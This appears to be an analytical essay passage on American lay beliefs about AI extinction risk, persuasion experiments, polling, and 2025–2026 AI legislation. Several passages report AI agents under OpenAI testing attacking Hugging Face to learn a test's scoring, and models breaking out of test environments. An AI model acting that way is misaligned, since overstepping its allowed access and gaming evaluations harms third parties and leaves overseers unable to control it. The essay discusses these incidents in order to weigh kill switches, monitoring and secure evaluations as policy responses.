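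That round's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified and no longer saw the risks as implausible scaremongering.

A real case may well persuade people better than a billionaire's warning, but the effect of the break-in can't be separated from the other changes Engagious made to the script. The new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it described AI as dehumanising, where the old one had said that AI makes people dumber. Participants also weren't assigned to the two scripts at random.

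After hearing about the break-in, participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which machines turn on people. Investigators had found that the agents were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored. Someone who thinks of *Terminator* may have more reason to worry but a less accurate explanation of what happened.

Events may also have done more than any single text to raise awareness of the danger. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a sharp rise in the share of Americans aware of the risk of extinction from AI ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). In an earlier exercise by the same group, the Existential Risk Observatory, about 7% of Americans had named AI unprompted. The post tentatively attributes the increase to faster progress and a "rogue AI summer" of incidents and press coverage, but acknowledges that there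 are few data points.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event, which means both men were evaluating an event they took part in.

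Of about 180 people present, 89 gave two estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
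| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so different starting points don't explain why newcomers changed theirs more. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. The drop among experts comes from two people and could easily be due to chance.

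Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who come out in the evening to hear an argument may also be unusually open to it. Without a control group, we can't tell how many would have changed their answers just from being asked twice. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unimpressed.

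The answer options exaggerate some of the changes. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would have moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which counts as a rise of 20 points.

Other studies without control groups found similar results. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Otto, 2023) summarises a study of 500 Americans and Dutch people by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the issue. After one article or video, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In a pilot by Wilson, who advocates public outreach on AI safety, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article.

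### Ten arguments and a decoy

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a small, informal attempt to compare arguments. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated again. The arguments were ten real ones and a decoy, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

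In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3%. The decoy was the third most compelling of the 11 arguments but the third worst at raising estimates. This makes it hard to treat "I found that compelling" as evidence that an argument changed someone's mind, which is a further problem for the Seismic test.

In the first, much smaller round, each argument had come with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. A split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 80 tries. People who hear warnings about AI in ordinary life will probably hear rebuttals too, so experiments that leave rebuttals out may overstate the effect of warnings.

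The most effective arguments described ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents, including one that presented AI as a second species, were less effective. This fits the polls in which more Americans worried about people using AI than about AI acting alone. But each argument had only about 45 readers, so the exact order is unreliable.

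The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter on the post offered a plausible reason. Participants' estimates of the chance of extinction had averaged 24% before they read anything, and the argument cited expert estimates such as 5%, which may have reassured many participants.

### Explaining the mechanism

*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports the best test of whether explanations increase worry, a randomized experiment by the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025. Half of the 403 American participants read one-sentence definitions of 16 possible harms, and the other half also read longer explanations with examples. The explanation of superintelligence illustrated instrumental convergence with an AI told to make as much money as possible.

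The people who read the explanations were 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. That figure is an average over all 16 harms, so the effect for superintelligence could have been larger. Many participants already knew something about AI and were already concerned, which left less room for change.

Even a precise null result would not show that the explanations failed. A man who thinks robots will wipe us out because they hate us could read about instrumental convergence, decide that hatred would not be the reason, and remain just as worried. His folk theory would be much closer to the experts' threat model, but his answer to a question about concern would be the same.

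*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. In the first experiment, one group read that Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, and a second group read that it could not. The first group rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100, compared with 12 for the second. But the first group rated AI in general as only about half a point more harmful on a seven-point scale, and was no more likely to support bans on advanced AI.

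A few sentences of description can greatly change how people think a particular AI works while barely changing how dangerous they consider AI in general. Describing an AI called Corion as able to feel also made people think it was more autonomous, even though the description did not mention autonomy, so talk of conscious machines may lead people to think such machines have goals of their own. But autonomy is one part of a threat model, and Pauketat and colleagues did not ask how an AI like Corion might cause a disaster.

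None of these experiments measured whether an expert explanation changes people's account of how a catastrophe would happen. A researcher could test this by randomly giving people either an explanation of how training can produce the wrong goal or an equally frightening text that describes no mechanism. A month later, participants would rate their worry and describe in their own words how AI might cause a disaster. Coders who did not know which text each person had read could check whether each description included an actor, a goal and the steps leading to the disaster. If the explanation worked, its readers would mention training more often and malice less often, even if both groups were equally worried.

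## How lay beliefs about AI danger enter politics

Two equally worried voters may want different laws because they explain the danger of AI differently. People who blame greedy companies tend to want those companies to pay, while people who fear a new species of machine tend to want nobody to build it. In 2025 and 2026, American politicians appealed to both worries, and to fears of misuse and of humans merging with machines. Some of their proposed remedies would reduce the dangers in the expert threat models even if the lay explanation behind the remedy is wrong. Others would do little, and a few could make a danger worse.

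### Making companies pay

Liability is the most direct remedy for greed. *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a Senate bill that would classify AI systems as "products" and let individuals, states and the federal government sue the companies that develop or deploy them. Liability applies whether greed, haste or poor engineering caused an accident, so it could also reduce some misuse and misalignment.

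Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a $2 billion test would remove a 1% chance that a model causes $500 billion of damage. The test would prevent an expected $5 billion of damage, so it is worth its cost to society. But a company worth $100 billion would expect to lose only 1% of that, or $1 billion, without the test, so it would save money by skipping it. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap for very large accidents, but not for extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

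In October 2025 staff working for Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. It recommended, among other measures, a "robot tax" on companies that replace workers. Such a tax could slow the first step of gradual disempowerment, but it would raise a lot of money only if companies kept replacing workers despite it. The government would then come to depend on revenue from AI, much as an oil state depends on oil, and would have less need of its citizens.

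Public ownership has also come up, and not only on the left. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* says that senior Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed acquiring shares in major AI companies, and that Sam Altman suggested OpenAI could give the government shares. Taxpayers would then get part of the profit, but the government, like any other shareholder, would also gain when the company grew faster. Officials might use their influence to end a race between American companies. But this remedy for greed could also make a coup easier, because a president who wanted to stay in power could use the same influence to get AI systems that obeyed him.

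### Stopping the machines, or keeping a switch

The replacement story leads more naturally to a halt or a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included AI researchers and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

A ban on superintelligence that every country obeyed would address much of the threat in the misalignment model, whatever its supporters believed about evolution. It would do less about gradual disempowerment, misuse and coups, all of which could happen with AI well short of superintelligence. A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. A ban is also harder to win support for than a slowdown, which more Americans prefer.

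A milder remedy is an off switch. On 23 July 2026 the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The government could also order a shutdown or restrict a risky model (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The bill would be most useful in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where people could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening. It would need to come with good monitoring, because people have to notice an attack before they can stop it.

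A mistaken idea of what makes AI dangerous does more harm when lawmakers write it into law. Many people think an AI must be conscious to be dangerous, and most Americans polled by the Sentience Institute supported a ban on sentient AI. A company could obey that ban by showing that its system feels nothing, but the system could still deceive its evaluators. A law about robots would likewise miss the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they had no bodies.

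### Limits on enhancement and on access

People who dread merging with machines can ask for limits on enhancement, such as a ban on brain implants for healthy people. Such limits would do almost nothing about the five expert threat models, since a company can train a misaligned system whether or not anyone has an implant. Accepting the merger could be worse, because someone who expects implants to keep humans in charge has less reason to insist that developers make AI safe first.

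Politicians who dislike the idea of people merging with machines have not focused on implants. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator and Christian conservative, gave a speech in September 2025 attacking transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans with technology, but that same month he co-sponsored the product liability bill. The most useful policy related to the merger story may be a requirement to keep people involved in important decisions, which doesn't depend on any belief about implants.

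Limits on access address the fear that people will misuse AI, and lay people and experts want much the same limits. If a model won't help strangers with the hardest step of making a biological weapon, fewer people can make one. But limiting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations also gives those organisations more power. Such limits also wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which came from agents that OpenAI itself was testing.

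### The left, the right and the September warnings

The first big fight on the right was over who could regulate AI. In June 2025 Senate Republicans tried to stop states from regulating it for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that they rewrote the measure so that states wanting certain broadband funding would have to comply. Its subtitle mentions "MTG vs. Skynet", after Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican who opposed the measure, and the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Greene argued that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, which is a fair reason not to restrict states for that long, whether or not anything like Skynet is possible. The Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the provision, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

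Some religious conservatives had concerns closer to the researchers' than to Braden's about the "last generation of pure humans". In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump supporting AI that cures diseases but opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody knows how to control. People without their faith can share this fear of losing control.

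The warnings of September 2026 made these arguments more urgent. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, described developers losing control of colluding AI agents as "science fiction come to life". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also drew on a milder version of the greed story, arguing that Congress should not repeat its mistake of letting social media companies regulate themselves. But he praised the biggest AI companies for wanting regulation, and proposed independent monitors inside every company. Common Dreams reported that his Democratic colleague Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their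 AI bill.

In a joint letter to the Senate on 16 September, campaign groups argued that advanced AI poses "plausibly existential risks" and that companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust. The groups asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The letter was published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), and its signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of corporations, to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. They could support the same measures without agreeing on whether corporate greed or the machines themselves were the greater danger.

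Congress acted more slowly than the letter writers. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), 11 AI bills had passed committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor.

### Opposition to data centres

Some politicians want to restrict data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, instead of the software. In December 2025 Sanders called for a national moratorium on building them. A video published with Baeza Garcia's article covers a one-year construction ban by Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, and includes an accusation that Democrats have sent mixed messages on the subject.

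Many people oppose data centres because of electricity bills, water use or noise. A national moratorium could slow AI regardless of why people support it, because developers need enormous amounts of computing power. A ban in one state is more likely to move the data centre to another state. People's reasons also affect how long their support lasts. A company can resolve these complaints by building its own power plant, using less water and paying the neighbours, without making the AI trained there any safer.

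### Trump and superintelligence

President Trump at first dismissed the danger. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction. Eight days later, he called fears of a superintelligence that could threaten human existence a hoax, announced an "AI Force" and refused to allow a slowdown (*Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, CBS News, 2026). He also suggested that a "high IQ" president was the only guardrail the country needed (*Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*, TechSpot, 2026).

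Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) describes Trump insisting that "robots" would not be attacking humans any time soon. This is a reasonable reply to someone who fears a robot attack like the one in *The Terminator*, and it may reassure worried voters who picture the danger only that way. It doesn't address the experts' concern about software that pursues the wrong goal.

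Trump's tone then changed. In November he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and on the 20th, the day after meeting China's leader Xi Jinping, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The Chinese government's brief account of the meeting gives few further details. Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" in October after meeting AI company leaders (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Meanwhile, the force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

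Public fear may have contributed to this change, but it wasn't the only pressure. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) dates a remarkable shift among administration officials to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. That shift came five months before the September warnings and concerned national security. National security can also be used to argue for faster AI development. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the administration could portray any slowdown as strategically dangerous by treating America's technological lead as a matter of national security.

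### Why liberals became more worried

Americans have also divided along political lines over AI danger. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares a 2023 survey with one from September 2026.

| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 |

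The rise among liberals is too large to be chance. If each survey included about 300 liberals, which is plausible, the margin of error would be about 5.7 points for each figure (0.98 ÷ √300) and about 8 points for the change. The one-point fall among conservatives could easily be chance.

Liberals' distrust of corporations doesn't by itself explain why they now worry more about AI than conservatives do, because they also distrusted big business in 2023, when they were no more worried than conservatives. Something must have linked that distrust to AI since then, perhaps the companies' growing wealth or their executives' meetings with Trump. In the Engagious focus groups, liberals were also readier than conservatives to believe AI executives' warnings, so distrust of companies doesn't simply turn into fear of AI. A liberal who doubts an executive's claim that a product is safe might still reasonably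 believe the same executive's warning that it is dangerous.

Presidential politics fits the figures better. Joe Biden was president in 2023 and Trump in 2026, and people tend to worry more about a danger when they don't trust the government to handle it. People also take cues from their party's leaders on subjects they know little about. If incidents and warnings were raising everyone's concern, Trump's dismissals could have held conservatives' concern down. But two surveys three years apart can't show when the gap opened, and if it already existed in August, Trump's September statements didn't cause it.

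The Politico poll, taken on 13–15 September after Trump had said he was not concerned, is a further reason for caution. Landymore reports that 44% of Trump's voters nonetheless wanted to pause AI development, slightly more than the 40% who wanted to continue. Among those who voted for his Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue. The two groups were closer on the danger itself, with 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Equal shares of each group were "almost certain" that AI could do it.

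The gap was wider when YouGov asked about AI risks in general. In a poll on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Some of the split may therefore reflect what people mean by "concerned" and "serious". A liberal who says she is concerned may partly mean that she disapproves of how Trump is handling AI, and may not think extinction is any more likely than she did in 2023.

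Presidential politics is the better supported of the two explanations, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Researchers could test it by showing some conservatives Trump's "hoax" statement and others his November remarks, then asking both groups how worried they are.

### Did AI matter in the midterms?

Democrats won the November 2026 elections and will take control of Congress in January. That result is poor evidence that voters cared about AI, since they were also voting on prices, health care and Trump. The best measure of how much they cared comes from before the campaign, when 6% of voters in The Argument's survey put AI among their top two issues. The September warnings may have raised that share.

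Even a small group of voters can matter in a close race. Suppose 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues, and a tenth of them switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of it. That would be 0.6% of all voters, and it would move the margin by 1.2 points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and adds it to the other. The tenth is an invented figure, and some voters may have switched in the opposite direction.

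Politicians and donors seem to expect AI to matter more in the next election. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) introduces a series on the 2028 presidential race that predicts far more campaign spending on AI than in the midterms. In the series, Moran urges Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast, and the Democrat Lori Trahan urges her party not to wait until 2028. But campaign money shows how much donors have at stake, and they may care about AI much more than voters do.

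### Three bills in December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows Hashim and colleagues' comparison, with the last row added.

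| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
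| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before any advanced model's release | Government safety standards, for internal use as well as release |
| Other powers | | | Liability for a model's unintended actions against others; limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Fear it addresses most directly | Companies hiding dangers | Companies releasing dangerous models | Companies policing themselves; AI escaping control |

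The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Getting from a 269-page draft of a broader law to this bill took seven weeks, which the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any issue. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The bill has no binding standards, so it falls short of the minimum that the September coalition asked for.

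The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act gave different reasons for the bill when they released its outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs objects that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Maloy says developers should show that they have done their homework, and wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Beyer cites recent incidents and experts' warnings. A voter who blames greed, a conservative who distrusts Washington and an AI researcher could each find a reason to support the bill.

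All three bills could reduce misuse, since evaluators can test whether a model helps people build weapons. For misalignment, the timing of the evaluation matters. The Hugging Face agents attacked before any release, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act also covers models that a company uses internally, which is closer to what researchers fear. But the Hugging Face agents were taking a test when they attacked, so the evaluations themselves need to be secure.

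Rules for every American developer would reduce the competitive pressure among them, and the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would do so most directly. None of the bills would bind developers in China. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills also do little about jobs or people becoming dependent on AI, which worry the public more often than extinction does. Gradual disempowerment could continue under all three bills. Outside evaluators might discover hidden loyalties that a developer had built into a model, which would make some coups harder. But a president could also use the power to block models to favour a loyal company, so the courts would need to be able to review its use.

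Timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the act passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, more than halfway through the three years in which Christiano sees a high risk of takeover.

Expert threat models can also lead directly to bills. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal testing centre track how well AI systems can develop their own successors. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill is a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. Few lay writers mention this danger, so folk theories had little influence on the bill.

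### Do voters need the right reasons?

People who care about AI safety disagree about whether the public's reasons for fearing AI matter. Some think broad fear is enough, even if the reasons for it are loose, because voters can demand action and legislators can ask experts to work out the details, as they do for aircraft or medicines. The September letter and the SAFE AI Act support this view, since their backers agreed on remedies while emphasising different dangers. The polling also supports it, since nearly everyone wants guardrails.

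In public health, the same wrong theory has led to both harmful and helpful policy. London's Victorian reformers believed that foul smells caused cholera, which gave them a reason to get rid of sewage but not to keep it out of drinking water. In the late 1840s they had cesspools flushed into the Thames, which supplied many people's drinking water, and probably made an epidemic worse. The same belief later helped persuade Parliament to pay for sewers that carried the waste well downstream, and London had no more major cholera epidemics after their completion.

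Others argue that support without good reasons is brittle or misdirected. A politician could weaken it by pointing out that no robots are attacking, or it could rise and fall with the party in power. People could also accept a law that sounds right but does little. For example, a voter who wants "guardrails" could support either the FRONTIER Act or a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. In October, Hashim (2026) criticised the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, says it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today, and fears that passing it could forestall stronger rules.

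Better explanations don't guarantee firmer support, since experts who know the arguments well still disagree. A strong law may also outlast the fear that produced it, because repealing a law takes effort.

A third view is that the public's values deserve weight even where the public is wrong about how AI would cause harm. AI developers are taking risks with other people's lives, and those people are entitled to a say whether or not they understand instrumental convergence. Someone can believe that a human should make decisions about parole or war without having a theory of AI. A patient may prefer to have a doctor involved even if the AI reads scans more accurately. But other people's values also count, including those of a patient who would rather have the more accurate reading.

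Respecting someone's values can also mean rejecting the policy they ask for. Suppose a man wants humans to stay in control of AI, believes that only conscious machines can escape control, and therefore supports a ban on conscious machines and nothing else. Under that ban, machines that aren't conscious could still escape control. A legislator who took his values seriously would vote for monitoring and limits on access instead, and would owe him an explanation.

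The dispute matters most when lawmakers must choose between similar proposals. Vague reasons were enough to defeat a ten-year ban on state AI laws, because almost any worry about AI was a reason to oppose it. They help much less in deciding whether a regulator should test models before release or before internal use. Few voters will have an opinion on this, so legislators will mostly hear about it from researchers, campaigners and the companies they want to regulate.
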